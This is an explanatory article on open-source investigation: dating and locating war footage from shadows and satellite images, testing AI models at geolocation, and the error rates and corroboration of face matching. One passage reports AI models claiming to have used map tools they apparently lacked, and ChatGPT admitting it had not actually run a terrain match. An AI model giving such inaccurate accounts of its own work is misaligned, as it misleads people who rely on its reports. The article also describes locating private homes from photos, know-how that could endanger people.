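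A real video provides almost the same triangle as the pole. Bellingcat's *Unsure When a Video or Photo was Taken?* (2021) uses a still of people watching an air strike on Zabid, in Yemen, on 12 May 2015. One man is 5.67 centimetres tall in the image and his shadow is 9.84 centimetres long, which again puts the sun at about 30 degrees. Zabid's latitude is about 14.2 degrees north, and on that date the sun was overhead at about 18.1 degrees north, so cos H is about 0.46 and the hour angle, H, is about 62.6 degrees. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so the sun was about four hours and ten minutes from solar noon. Solar noon fell at about 12.03 p.m. by local clocks, so the video was recorded at about 7.53 a.m. or 4.14 p.m.

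Shadows point roughly west in the morning and roughly east in the afternoon, so a shadow's direction shows whether the morning or the afternoon time is correct. Bellingcat calculated a time of 4.14 p.m. using SunCalc, a website that gives the sun's position for any place and date.

That precision is misleading, because small errors in measuring the shadow shift the answer. The man's shadow measured 1.74 times his height. Fifteen minutes earlier the ratio would have been 1.51, and fifteen minutes later 2.02. Bellingcat therefore recommends giving a window of time. In a test on a photograph from Jerusalem, the method gave 9.37 a.m. and the camera's data 9.43. But this was only one photograph, and it met the method's conditions of level ground, little lens distortion, and an object and shadow roughly at right angles to the camera. Shaky footage of people running often meets none of these conditions.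 The method is also weaker around noon, when the length of a shadow hardly changes. The calculation will also produce a time if the date supplied is false.

Investigators can run the calculation in reverse when they know the time but not the place. Bellingcat's *Shadow Finder* maps every point on Earth where an object could cast a shadow of the given length at that moment. When the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, these points form a ring with a radius of roughly 6,700 kilometres, so the tool can rule out a claimed location but can't identify the street where the footage was recorded.

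Shadows helped to establish the order of events in Minab, in southern Iran, where missiles hit a Revolutionary Guard compound and the girls' school next to it on 28 February 2026. President Trump blamed Iran for the explosion at the school, but Bellingcat found that a newly released video appeared to contradict him, according to an AP report in The Times of Israel, *New clip further implicates US in deadly strike on Iran girls’ school*. Bellingcat's *Two Waves of Bombing* examines two more videos, which Iran's foreign ministry released later. Shadows in one of them show that it was filmed between 10.30 and 11.30 a.m. The other shows a missile impact that also appears in an earlier video, which was filmed between 1.30 and 2.30 p.m., judging by its shadows. Footage of the smouldering school matched the morning window, so the missiles apparently struck the school in the first of the two waves.

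The ministry had claimed there were two waves, and it had an obvious interest in the story. One of its videos contained annotations and a few frames out of order. But Bellingcat could use the shadows to test the claim without relying on the ministry's word.

### Strikes that the Emirates did not acknowledge

Establishing where and when footage was recorded can expose a misleading account even when nobody in the footage has been identified. Iran began attacking the United Arab Emirates on the same day as the Minab strike. The Emirati authorities warned that publishing images of strikes was illegal and told the public to rely on official sources. Bellingcat's *The War You're Not Allowed to See* (2026) compares the official statements with videos and satellite images.

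The local media office attributed a fire at the oil port of Fujairah on 3 March to debris from a successful interception. But a video recorded from a vessel shows an apparently intact drone descending behind the storage tanks just before an explosion. NASA's fire-detection data show fires there on three consecutive days, and a satellite image from 7 March shows at least three destroyed tanks. At the Warda apartment complex in Dubai, two videos from different angles show a drone flying into the 19th floor on 1 March, although that day's official statements attributed the sounds heard across Dubai to successful interceptions.

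The evidence in other cases is weaker. Dubai's media office said shrapnel had caused a "limited" fire at the Burj Al Arab hotel. Footage shows flames reaching about 30 metres, so "limited" was a poor description, but the case for a direct hit rests on a weapons researcher's reading of the damage. Bellingcat also found no images to support several official reports of deaths and injuries from falling debris. The lack of images is weak evidence that those reports were false, because the police were arresting people for filming.

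A separate count by ACLED, which records political violence around the world, supports the general picture. ACLED had logged at least 42 successful Iranian strikes on the Emirates by 16 March, according to *Luca Nevola on Iranian strikes targeting the United Arab Emirates* (Nevola, 2026).

### Who could have been there

Knowing where and when footage was recorded narrows down who could be in it. If it was filmed on the wrong side of a front line, as the staged dashcam video from Donetsk was, the story about the people in it is false, whoever they are. If the location matches the story, the investigator can rule out anyone shown to have been elsewhere at the time, even face-matching software's top match.

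Bellingcat recognised an RSF commander known as Abu Lulu, who had appeared in earlier footage of the war, by his distinctive white scarf in at least three videos from the berm at El Fasher. In one he taunts ten captives sitting in a line and makes them praise the RSF before the shooting starts. In another he shoots a wounded man at close range. A scarf is poor evidence of identity because anyone can wear one, but three clips of a man in a white scarf are much more likely to show the same person if they were recorded close together, around the same killings, than if they come from unknown places. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Displacement, detentions, and killings following the RSF takeover of El Fasher* gives his full name as Elfateh Abdullah Idris Adam and documents at least six recordings of him executing detainees or firing at bodies.

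The best support for the identification came from the RSF, Abu Lulu's own side. Burke (2025), in *Sudan*, reported that the RSF announced it had detained several fighters and released pictures that appeared to show him in handcuffs. The RSF had little reason to arrest a man who had not been there. The BBC's *'Our job is only killing'* describes a clip in which an injured captive tells Abu Lulu "I know you", which suggests that the captive knew him personally, although the words the BBC quotes don't include a name.

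Showing that someone was in a city proves much less than showing that they were at a killing. The Centre for Information Resilience identified the RSF's deputy commander, Abdulrahim Hamdan Dagalo, in El Fasher on 26 October and 4 November. The killings at the berm happened between those dates, but the sightings do not place him there on 27 October or show what he knew about the killings.

### How well AI models geolocate photos

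In June 2025, Bellingcat began regularly testing how well AI models locate photographs. The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025) reports that 20 models each tried to locate 25 travel photographs in the first round, with Google Lens, a reverse image search tool, as the control. A few ChatGPT models narrowly beat Google Lens, and the rest did worse. Bellingcat's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* describes a rerun that August with 24 models. The testers dropped five photographs they had published since the first round, because a model might have seen them, and scored each answer from 0 to 10 for how accurate and specific it was.

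Google's AI Mode came first, while GPT-5 did worse than an older OpenAI model. Only AI Mode recognised a beach at Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Many older models had chosen Scheveningen, a Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel on its pier, and two versions of GPT-5 chose France. Most models invented something at some point. Eliot Higgins, quoted in Willison (2025), had compared such tools to an electric whisk, saying that they do the same job faster but somebody still has to check the result.

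The models have since become much better. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports a test on 6,000 social media photographs, which the models had to locate without web search or other tools. Half of the guesses by Anthropic's best model, Mythos Preview, fell within 37 kilometres of the right place, and 23.7 per cent fell within one kilometre. The median error for the top 0.01 per cent of players of GeoGuessr, an online game of guessing locations from Google Street View, was 151 kilometres. Anthropic concluded that its models were approaching superhuman ability. But the players and the models saw different images, and an investigator with a satellite map and several hours should do better than a player guessing quickly.

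For Bellingcat, Postma and Ramalho (2026) tested Anthropic's claim in October, in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, with 52 photographs that had never been online. The best models placed more than half of them within 25 kilometres, and several models placed at least ten within one kilometre. Because GeoGuessr's scoring hardly separates an error of 500 metres from one of five kilometres, Postma and Ramalho also used a second score that rewards each tenfold reduction in error equally. A few hundred metres can matter a great deal. In one of the Minab videos, Bellingcat could not tell whether a missile had hit the school or another building about 100 metres away, so even an answer within one kilometre would not have helped.

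*AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), by the fact-checking desk of the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), describes a smaller test in November that used ten photographs from colleagues' phones. The free version of ChatGPT had a median error of 0.39 kilometres. Google's Gemini had a median error of 259 kilometres and placed a Los Angeles street in Japan. The testers ran each photograph only once, so a couple of lucky or unlucky guesses could change the ranking. ChatGPT could also search the web, and for a picture of a Chilean pier it found a government decree that mentioned a pier.

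The testers noticed that when a model keeps searching after settling on the wrong place, it can collect more material that seems to support that place. A model's account of its own work may also be unreliable. Some models described using map tools that they may not have had full access to, and ChatGPT's later explanation was that it had not actually run a terrain match in Google Earth. A model's answer is therefore best treated as a candidate location, which a person then has to match feature by feature.

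### Missing images and private homes

Every match needs a reliable reference image, and governments and companies control many of these images. Williams (2026) found in *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank* that free images of Gaza and parts of the West Bank from the EU's Sentinel satellites had been reaching the public 24 hours late since 28 March 2026, with no announcement of the delay. An EU spokesperson said the delay was unrelated to events in Gaza and was meant to reduce threats from the wider war, including Iran's attacks on its neighbours. When Israeli forces demolished homes in Hebron in October, a satellite photographed the city on the 26th, but the image of its western half appeared only on the 27th.

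A day's delay slows a fact-check but does not destroy the evidence. Restrictions by commercial satellite companies do more harm, because the free optical images from Sentinel, with pixels ten metres across at best, are too coarse to show a body. Bellingcat's El Fasher investigation used satellite images from Planet Labs and Vantor. Planet restricted its images of the Middle East in March 2026, and the following month Bellingcat (2026) released a tool that maps damage in Iran and the Gulf.

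Reference images can also be doctored. *Satellite Imagery, manipulation and account transparency* (Strick, 2026) describes a Russian military site near St Petersburg that was hidden on Yandex Maps under copied squares of fake trees. Images from other providers showed the buildings underneath.

Geolocation works just as well on a private home. A photograph from a kitchen window may show enough rooftops to locate the window, and AI models make the search easy for people who lack the skill or patience for it. Anthropic argues that the effort such searches take, more than secrecy, has protected many people until now. In a related test, the company gave six models a week of old Twitter posts from each of 1,697 anonymised users and asked where each user lived. At least one model reliably placed 135 of them, or 8 per cent, within a kilometre of home. Anthropic attributed 23 of those results mostly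 to luck. Another 95 users had mentioned something like a student hall or a street, and the remaining 17 had revealed where they lived only through details such as slang, transit lines and local sports teams.

Footage of a strike can put whoever recorded it at risk, because the sightlines used to locate an explosion also reveal where the camera was. If the camera was on a balcony, publishing its position gives away an address. The legal advice group Detained in Dubai told Bellingcat that the Emirati authorities had detained a Vietnamese national who posted footage of the Fujairah strike. Bellingcat linked only to videos that mainstream outlets or professional journalists had already published, or that had been widely viewed on social media.

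## How face matching works and how often it errs

The place and time of a video can rule people out, but they rarely identify the person shown. When nobody has suggested a name, investigators often run the face through matching software. The best programs hardly ever err on a sharp portrait, but they can match a blurred still from Telegram to the wrong person. The reliability of a result depends on the picture, the size of the gallery and the threshold the operator has set.

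### From a face to a score

Face comparison and face search use the same basic process. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, explains it in a talk for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests matching programs from around the world:

1. The program finds the face in the picture and aligns it, so that the eyes and mouth sit in roughly the same place every time.
2. A neural network turns the aligned face into a list of numbers, which engineers call an embedding or template.
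3. The program compares this list with the list from another picture and calculates a similarity score.
4. If the score reaches a threshold that the system's owner has chosen, the program reports a match.

The individual numbers don't stand for features such as the length of the nose. Engineers train the network on many pictures of many people, adjusting it until two pictures of one person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. A common way to score two lists, *a* and *b*, is cosine similarity:

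similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Real lists contain hundreds of numbers, but if each face had only two, the faces (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would score 0.

To interpret a face matching score, an investigator needs to know how often two different people score that high. A score of 0.8 does not mean an 80 per cent chance that the pictures show the same person, and developers use different scales, some running from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000. Grother gives the example of two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A program from 2014 gave them a score of 2,521, but 48 per cent of pairs of different people would also reach that score, so it was useless as evidence. A program from 2025 gave them only 0.41, but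 fewer than one in two million pairs of different people score that high on its scale.

### Two kinds of error

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that a system wrongly accepts as the same person. The miss rate is the share of comparisons between two pictures of the same person that the system wrongly rejects. In a search, a miss means the system fails to return a person who is in the gallery.

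Moving the threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other. Suppose four pairs of pictures showing the same person score 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80, and four pairs showing different people score 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.40. A threshold of 0.45 produces one miss and no false matches. A threshold of 0.30 produces no misses but one false match. Only a better program or a better picture can reduce both errors at once.

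Grother gives an example of a search with Clearview AI's software that returns nothing at a threshold of 45. If the operator lowers the threshold to 42, two leads appear, with scores of 43.1 and 42.8. This is a reasonable way to find leads, but a name that appears only after the threshold is lowered is likely to be weaker evidence.

### Why a search is harder than a comparison

The risk of a false match grows with the gallery, and NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives the relationship for programs that compare the unknown face with every face in turn:

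chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − false match rate)ᴺ

N is the number of faces in the gallery. While the chance of a false match is small, it is about N times the false match rate, so a gallery ten times larger raises it about tenfold.

Apple claims a false match rate of about one in a million for Face ID, which is low enough for unlocking a phone. At the same rate, a search through ten million faces would return ten false matches on average, and only about one search in 22,000 would return none.

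Suppose an investigator searches for an unknown soldier in a gallery of 10 million photos, using a program that makes one error in a million comparisons between strangers. The search will return 10 false matches on average. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the soldier is in the gallery, and the program misses him 10 per cent of the time when he is, the expected number of true matches is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Over many such searches, only about 4 per cent of the matches would be right (0.45/10.45).

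An investigator would look at the highest-scoring match first, and it should be right more than 4 per cent of the time because the right person usually outscores strangers. But even if the soldier came first whenever the program returned him, the top result would be right in only 45 per cent of searches. In the rest, he is not in the database or the program misses him, and a stranger comes first.

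A stricter threshold would make matches much more reliable, but the program would fail to recognise more of the soldiers who are in the gallery. If the threshold cut the false match rate to one in a billion and doubled the miss rate to 20 per cent, the search would return an average of 0.01 false matches and 0.40 true ones, so about 98 per cent of matches would be right.

The number of searches also matters. NIST gives the example of a casino that checks 10,000 visitors a day against a list of 500 known cheats. At a false match rate of one in a million, one search in 2,000 raises a false alarm, which makes five a day. A volunteer group that runs hundreds of soldiers' faces through a large gallery has the same problem, but cannot check in person, as casino staff can.

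The formula does not apply to every search system. Some adjust their scores to the gallery, so their false alarm rate stays roughly constant as the gallery grows. Others, including many that police have traditionally used, have no threshold and always return a fixed number of the closest faces. If the person is not in the gallery, every face they return is a false match.

### Why lookalikes make it worse

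The formula treats all strangers as equally likely to match, but false matches are much more common between people of the same sex, age group and origin. In NIST's tests, false matches were perhaps 10 to 100 times less likely between people from different groups than within a group. A gallery made from a Russian social network is full of young Russian men, the people most likely to resemble an unknown Russian soldier, so a false match rate measured on random pairs of people from around the world would be far too low for that search.

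Relatives are even harder to tell apart. The software usually can't distinguish identical twins, and siblings can also get high match scores. A soldier's brother may well have a profile on the same network, perhaps with a clearer photo than the soldier's own.

A larger gallery also contains closer lookalikes. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues measured this with American police mugshots in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026). For each man, they removed his pictures from the gallery and had a program find the most similar stranger. The average similarity was 0.18 in a gallery of 500 pictures, 0.25 in one of 5,000 and 0.41 in one of 24,000. Police in Michigan searched a far larger gallery, of 49 million photographs, before they wrongly arrested Robert Williams.

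One way to check a face match is to run the face through several programs and see whether they agree. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this check using ten copies of one program, trained from different starting points. Each copy searched a gallery of 12,926 men, and a result was accepted only if all ten ranked the same man first. With good pictures, the copies agreed in 99.9 per cent of searches for men who were in the gallery. When the man was absent, all ten still agreed on the same wrong man about 6 per cent of the time.

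With pictures shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels, the ten copies agreed on a match for only 28 per cent of the men who were in the gallery and 2 per cent of those who were not. If an unknown man has an even chance of being in the gallery, a unanimous result from such a picture is right about nine times in ten. A single low score would justify much less confidence. However, a gallery of millions would contain more lookalikes for the copies to agree on. All ten copies were also trained on the same pictures, so programs from different companies might agree on a wrong person less often.

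*Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) describes another check, which uses other photographs of the top candidate. If the candidate is the unknown person, their other pictures in the gallery should also rank near the top. If only one picture does, the match may be due to a chance similarity in pose or lighting. An investigator can do a rough version of this check by comparing the unknown face by eye with several photographs from the candidate's profile.

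### Accuracy in NIST's tests

On good pictures, the best programs do far better than the 4 per cent example suggests. *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a page by Neurotechnology, which takes part in the tests, reports that the most accurate program missed 0.12 per cent of people in a gallery of 12 million mugshots. At the threshold used, 0.3 per cent of searches for people not in the gallery gave a false alarm. If the program compares faces one by one, this implies about one false match in four billion comparisons. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* credits the French company Idemia with the equivalent result, 99.88 per cent correct.

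Programs have improved since then. Grother put a portrait from 2004 into a gallery with 12 million other people and searched it with ten programs in 2026. Searches with pictures taken between 2003 and 2021, including one in full profile, returned the portrait in first place with a high score. Searches with a few other pictures still failed, and for one of them the portrait was not among the first 50 results. The test used only one person's photographs, so it shows what the programs can do but doesn't provide an error rate. According to Grother, a leading recent program will find a person if they are in the gallery, the gallery picture is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image and its quality is reasonable.

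Face matching is much less reliable on poor pictures. Pangelinan and colleagues note that programs with near-perfect results on good images can raise false alarms in more than 20 per cent of searches on poor ones. In an older evaluation, NIST (2019) found that for at least 5 per cent of images the right person often ranked first, but with a score too low to distinguish the match from a false one.

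The table applies the earlier calculation to several situations. The first four rows assume a 50 per cent chance that the person is in the gallery, and the last assumes 5 per cent. The 10 per cent miss rate for poor pictures is an assumption, and the real rate may be much higher.

| Search | False matches expected | True matches expected | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million faces, false match rate of one in a million, 10% missed | 10 | 0.45 | 4% |
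| 10 million faces, false match rate of one in a billion, 20% missed | 0.01 | 0.40 | 98% |
| 12 million mugshots, best result above | 0.003 | 0.50 | 99% |
| Poor pictures, false alarms in 20% of searches, 10% missed | 0.22 | 0.45 | 67% |
| The same, but only a 5% chance that the person is in the gallery | 0.22 | 0.045 | 17% |

An investigator who uses a public face search site usually doesn't know its match threshold or the size of its gallery, which the site may not disclose. Nobody can know in advance whether an unknown soldier ever posted a photograph of himself. Evidence from outside the picture can raise a low probability that a match is correct.

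Error rates also differ between groups of people. In NIST's 2019 tests, false positive rates often varied by factors of 10 to more than 100, while miss rates usually varied by factors below three. False positives were most common among West African, East African and East Asian people and least common among Eastern Europeans. Women, the elderly and the very young also had higher false positive rates. Exceptions included some Chinese programs that do well on Chinese faces, and several developers have since narrowed the gaps.

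Newer figures show that false alarm rates can still differ widely between demographic groups. NIST searched a gallery of about 350,000 people and set each program's threshold so that one search in 500 would raise a false alarm when the person sought was an Eastern European woman who was not in the gallery. For one program, the rate was one in 16 for East Asian women and about one in 1,300 for Eastern European men, an 80-fold difference. Part of this difference arose because the gallery contained 5.5 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European men, which gave more chances for a false match. Dividing by 5.5 leaves a roughly 15-fold difference that comes from the program.

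False match rates vary even more widely when age is also considered. In one-to-one comparisons with another program, the threshold was meant to give a false match rate of about one in 33,000 overall. The actual rate was about one in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, one in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. With the same program and threshold, a search for an unknown fighter from Sudan is therefore probably more likely to return the wrong person than a search for a Russian soldier.

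Better photographs would not remove these differences. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false positives come mainly from real similarity between faces and occur even in pristine portraits. One cause of the differences is training a program on too few faces from some groups. Misses depend much more on photography. For example, a miss is more likely when a picture of a dark-skinned person is underexposed.

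Misses also rise as the gallery picture ages, especially if it shows a teenager. When NIST searched for people ten years after they were photographed at a border in their early teens, Clearview AI's program from February 2024 missed 22.3 per cent of the men and 15.5 per cent of the women. Accuracy was best for people between 30 and 60. Many soldiers are in their early twenties, and the only public picture of a soldier that age may come from his school days.

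### Faces in war footage

Grother uses the term "capture envelope" for the conditions under which face recognition works. Ideally the head turns no more than about five degrees from the camera, the light is even, the eyes are open and nothing covers the face. War footage often fails to meet several of these conditions at once. A helmet hides the hairline and shades the eyes, a scarf or a new beard covers the jaw, and the camera shakes. Telegram and other platforms then compress the file.

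Poor image quality can lower or raise the match score. Pangelinan and colleagues set a threshold on good pictures and then blurred or shrank the pictures they searched with. In the worst conditions the program recognised fewer than 2 per cent of the people who were in the gallery, because nearly all the scores fell below the threshold. It still correctly rejected almost everyone who was not in the gallery, so most searches returned no match. But Grother shows that comparisons with tiny faces, about 32 by 24 pixels, can produce high scores for two different people, and that turning the head away from the camera raises both misses and false matches. NIST explains that the effect of poor quality on false matches depends on the program. An investigator can't safely assume that a high score means the same for a bad picture as for a good one.

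When a face is blurred, it is better to look for a clearer picture than to sharpen the face with AI, which invents detail that the camera never recorded. Even a short video contains hundreds of frames, and another witness may have filmed the same person from closer up.

Wounded and dead people are the hardest to identify from their faces. Grother lists injury among the remaining causes of error, along with very poor image quality, long-term ageing and children. A dead person's eyes may be closed, the expression is slack, and blood or swelling can change the outline of the face. NIST's main search tests use mugshots, visa portraits and border photographs, so their error rates don't apply to pictures of the dead. Software can still produce a useful lead. GIJN's *Facial Recognition Made Easy*, a guide for reporters by Henk van Ess, describes how journalists used face comparison to link a body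 found in Paraguay to a Serbian drug smuggler. Their headline said only that the dead man was "likely" the smuggler.

### How well people check the results

Most guidance tells investigators to have a person review the software's results. This helps less than it seems, because people are poor at matching strangers' faces.

Argueta and colleagues summarise several studies of professional examiners. In a study by White and colleagues, trained facial examiners compared a photograph with the eight most similar pictures that an older program had found among more than a million passport images. They found the right person about 70 per cent of the time. Clothier and colleagues later found that more accurate programs make the examiner's task harder, because the wrong faces on the list look more like the person in the photograph. Heyer and colleagues tested Australian government examiners with lists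 of 10, 50 and 100 faces. Longer lists led to more false alarms and fewer correct identifications, and quick judgments were more accurate than slow ones. In the Williams case, the list had 243 faces, and the examiner chose the ninth.

Some people are much better at matching faces than others. Grother cites a 2018 study that compared three groups: forensic examiners, other people who review faces for work, and "super-recognisers", who have an unusual natural talent for faces. The groups did equally well on average, but individuals within each group varied widely, and some made no mistakes. A job title or certificate is therefore weak evidence of a particular person's skill. Grother concludes that software is now far better than people at comparing strangers' faces, especially when the person is tired, untrained, in a hurry or looking at faces from an unfamiliar group.

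Argueta and colleagues also tested how witnesses respond to a lookalike returned by a search. They had 104 students study photographs of a man, take a one-minute break and then look at six pictures, one at a time. When the man was among the six, 55 per cent of the choices were right. In other line-ups the researchers replaced him with the closest-matching stranger from a gallery. The students picked that stranger in 8 per cent of line-ups when the gallery had 500 pictures, 9 per cent when it had 5,000, and 20 per cent when it had 24,000. Students who picked anyone when the gallery had 24,000 pictures were also slightly more confident than those who did so when it had 5,000.

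The students worked from memory, and all the faces belonged to Black men from one collection of mugshots. An investigator who can put two pictures side by side has an easier task, so the 20 per cent figure does not apply directly. The effect probably still runs in the same direction, because the search selects the faces that are hardest to tell apart. A reviewer who agrees with the software may be seeing the same resemblance that produced a false match, so that agreement is not independent corroboration.

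Changes in hairstyle caused particular trouble. Students sometimes rejected genuine pictures of a man because he had braids in one and cropped hair in another. A conscript with a shaved head may also look like a different person from the man in his old holiday photographs.

Grother identifies a few tasks at which people may still beat software. One is recognising someone they know well, so a relative's or comrade's recognition can be better evidence than a stranger's careful comparison. Another is ruling out a match because a small feature in one picture, such as a mole, should appear in the other but doesn't. People may also be better at telling siblings or twins apart in clear pictures. Reviewers can therefore use their time best by looking for reasons to reject a candidate match.

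### The tools investigators use

Comparison tools need only two pictures, not a gallery. Microsoft's Azure Face service can test whether two faces match, but in 2022 the company began requiring customers to apply for access to that function. Betaface compares faces for free and gives a score from 0 to 100 per cent. GIJN's guide advises checking further only when the score is above 80 per cent. This threshold saves time, but a score of 80 per cent does not mean an 80 per cent chance of a match. Microsoft's Video Indexer follows a person through a video without naming them. This helps to establish who stood where in a crowd, as reporters did with footage of the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

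Face search tools differ mainly in which photos they search. PimEyes looks for faces on public websites. At the time of GIJN's guide, anyone could upload a picture, but after three free searches the site charged for access to the source photographs. FaceCheck is slower. Search for Faces covers TikTok and the Russian network VKontakte. FindClone, which many investigators of the war in Ukraine have used, also searches VKontakte. Search for Faces and FindClone are therefore useful for identifying Russian soldiers but much less useful for identifying fighters from Sudan. GIJN warns that PimEyes, FaceCheck and Search for Faces don't explain their methods or where they are based, so users can't tell what happens to the photos they upload. Searching for a vulnerable witness could give that person's picture to an unknown company.

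Clearview AI serves police and other government agencies, so most journalists and volunteers can't use it. The largest galleries that police now search hold over 70 billion images, according to Argueta and colleagues.

Publicly available face recognition services can suggest a name quickly. In March 2022 Ramzan Kadyrov, the leader of Chechnya, posted a video of a bearded soldier in front of a line of tanks. *Online Sleuths Are Using Face Recognition to ID Russian Soldiers* (Simonite, 2022) reports that the head of a French training company took a screenshot and, within about an hour, used such services to find a likely name, Hussein Mezhidov, and an Instagram account. Mezhidov was a commander close to Kadyrov, which fits the video, but Simonite rightly treats the name as probable.

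A face search can help even when it finds no match for the person in question. American and British media published a photograph of a man in uniform, describing him as a retired Russian general whom Moscow had called back to fight in Ukraine. Fact-checkers at the Belgian magazine Knack ran his face through PimEyes and found no other pictures of him. But the tool recognised two other people in the photograph, and further research showed that the supposed general was a former border guard.

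## From a face match to a name, and what the name proves

An investigator should treat any face match as a lead, as the fact-checkers at Knack did. Once the match has produced a candidate, the investigator looks for evidence about him that doesn't depend on his face. That evidence is stronger if it fits few other people and comes from a separate source.

### How much corroboration adds

In the earlier example, a search through ten million photos for an unknown soldier produced ten false matches for every 0.45 true ones, so only about 4 per cent of the matches were right. Suppose the investigator also geolocates the video and learns from a captured document which division held that stretch of the front. If one person in 1,000 in the gallery serves in that division, checking where each candidate served cuts the false matches from 10 to 0.01 on average. The real soldier passes the check, so:

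share of matches that are right = 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.01) = 98%

The stricter threshold in the earlier example also made 98 per cent of matches right, but the software then missed twice as many soldiers. Corroboration does not increase the number missed. Weaker evidence helps less. About 82 per cent of the matches are right if the evidence fits one gallery member in 100, and about 31 per cent if it fits one in 10.

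The calculation assumes that the investigator can find out where every candidate served. A candidate with an empty profile stays on the list. It also assumes that false matches are no more likely than anyone else in the gallery to fit the extra evidence. This is often wrong, because false matches tend to share the soldier's sex, age and origin. Suppose the only extra evidence is that the soldier is a young man from the North Caucasus. Few people in the gallery fit that description, but perhaps half of the ten false matches do. Five false matches then remain, and only 8 per cent of the matches are right.

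### Evidence that only looks separate

Now suppose the investigator knows nothing about the soldier's unit, opens the matching profile and finds a division's badge on it. The badge adds no evidence beyond the face match, because the investigator had no unit to compare it with. If the software had returned a different stranger, the investigator would have accepted the unit on that profile just as readily. The badge rules out none of the ten false matches, so the chance that the match is right is still about 4 per cent. The same badge would have been strong evidence if the investigator had established that the soldier belonged to that division before opening the profile.

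An investigator can also count good evidence twice. If he knows the division, he might search only the 10,000 people in its social network group instead of all ten million photos. At a false match rate of one in a million, that search returns 0.01 false matches on average, the same as before. He can't then cite the candidate's membership of the division as further evidence, because everyone he searched belongs to it.

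Even a small risk of copying makes the check much less reliable. Suppose that in one case out of ten, the document that names the division is based on the social media profile, perhaps because an anonymous Telegram channel ran the same face search and published the result. In those cases the check removes no false matches. Averaged over many searches, about 2.2 false matches survive for every true one, and the share of correct matches falls from 98 per cent to about 31 per cent.

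The more details an investigator compares, such as a candidate's home town, school, friends, tattoos and motorcycle, the more likely it is that one will match the video by coincidence. If he tries 20 unrelated details, each of which fits one stranger in 1,000, and accepts the candidate when any one of them fits, about 69 per cent of the matches are right.

Investigations combine these kinds of evidence. The Insider was trying to name a fighter it called the "sadistic cowboy", who appeared in videos by the Russian outlets RIA Novosti and RT. Its reporters found a group photo of fighters from the Chechen "Akhmat" forces, with a man in a cap at the centre who looked very much like him. They ran that man's face through FindClone, which returned a VKontakte profile that had come up before, this time with a score of 73 per cent. They wrote that in practice a score above 70 per cent leaves no doubt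 about a person's identity.

That is too confident. The score is not a probability, and it links the profile only to the man in the cap, whom the reporters matched to the man in the videos by eye. Their next step was better because it linked the profile's owner directly to the footage, using a different program and a different gallery. They took a picture that the owner had posted on Facebook in 2019 and searched for it with PimEyes, which returned stills from the original videos. A close lookalike or a brother might still pass both searches, since both depend on the same face. The group photo places the man in it among Akhmat fighters, which would corroborate the match if the reporters knew from another source that the "cowboy" served with them.

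In spring 2022, a three-hour surveillance video from a courier service in Belarus appeared online, showing men in military uniform packing televisions, car batteries and an electric scooter. Aric Toler, then research director at Bellingcat, used FindClone to identify several of them as Russian soldiers sending loot home from Ukraine, according to a news report that the AI Incident Database reposted. The uniforms and location support that description, but they fit thousands of soldiers, so they do little to distinguish the right man from a lookalike. A sender's name on a parcel form would be much stronger evidence, provided the form came from the courier and nobody had added the name after a face search.

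### Keeping a record that others can check

Outsiders can judge whether evidence is independent only if the investigator has recorded where each piece came from. Two documents set out how to keep such records. Bellingcat and Global Legal Action Network's *Methodology for Online Open Source Investigations into Incidents Taking Place in Ukraine* (December 2022) is a working manual for one team. It grew out of a 2018 workshop on evidence of atrocities in Yemen, and in a mock English court hearing in 2021, lawyers attacked a piece of evidence gathered under a draft of it. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020; final edition 2022), from the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley, is broader. It gives principles from which each organisation can write its own procedures.

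| Stage | Ukraine methodology | Berkeley Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | A browser plug-in records every page the investigator opens, and a log lists the search terms | At least the web address, the page's source code and an image of the whole page |
| Preservation | A partner organisation, Mnemonic, archives the material | An untouched original, separate working copies and backups, with one copy in another place |
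| Analysis | Place, time and agreement with other material, including evidence that points away from a violation | The source, the file and its content, then support from outside the file |
| Review | Three reviewing investigators, besides the lead and six who do the first investigation | Peer review where circumstances and confidentiality allow |
| Stated confidence | Phrases such as "suggests" or "strongly indicates", with no formal grades | A list of gaps and uncertainties, and any evidence that favours the accused |

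Investigators who follow the Berkeley Protocol also record a hash value for each file, a string of characters that a computer calculates from the file's contents. If anyone alters the file, the calculation gives a different string. A matching hash shows that the file has not changed since the investigator collected it, but not whether it was already a deepfake.

The search log is important for identifications because it lets a reviewer see how many faces, programs and details an investigator tried before one of them fitted. Both documents also require investigators to look for the earliest copy of each item, which helps to expose what the protocol calls circular reporting, where several sources repeat one another. The protocol says investigators should describe this as the first copy they found online, because an older one may have circulated in a private chat or been deleted.

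Repeating a search may still give different results. One of the Ukraine investigators found hardly any relevant posts with a new research account, because the platforms took about a week to adjust to his interest in obscure Ukrainian and Russian material. Investigators therefore have to record the account and search engine they used as well as their search terms.

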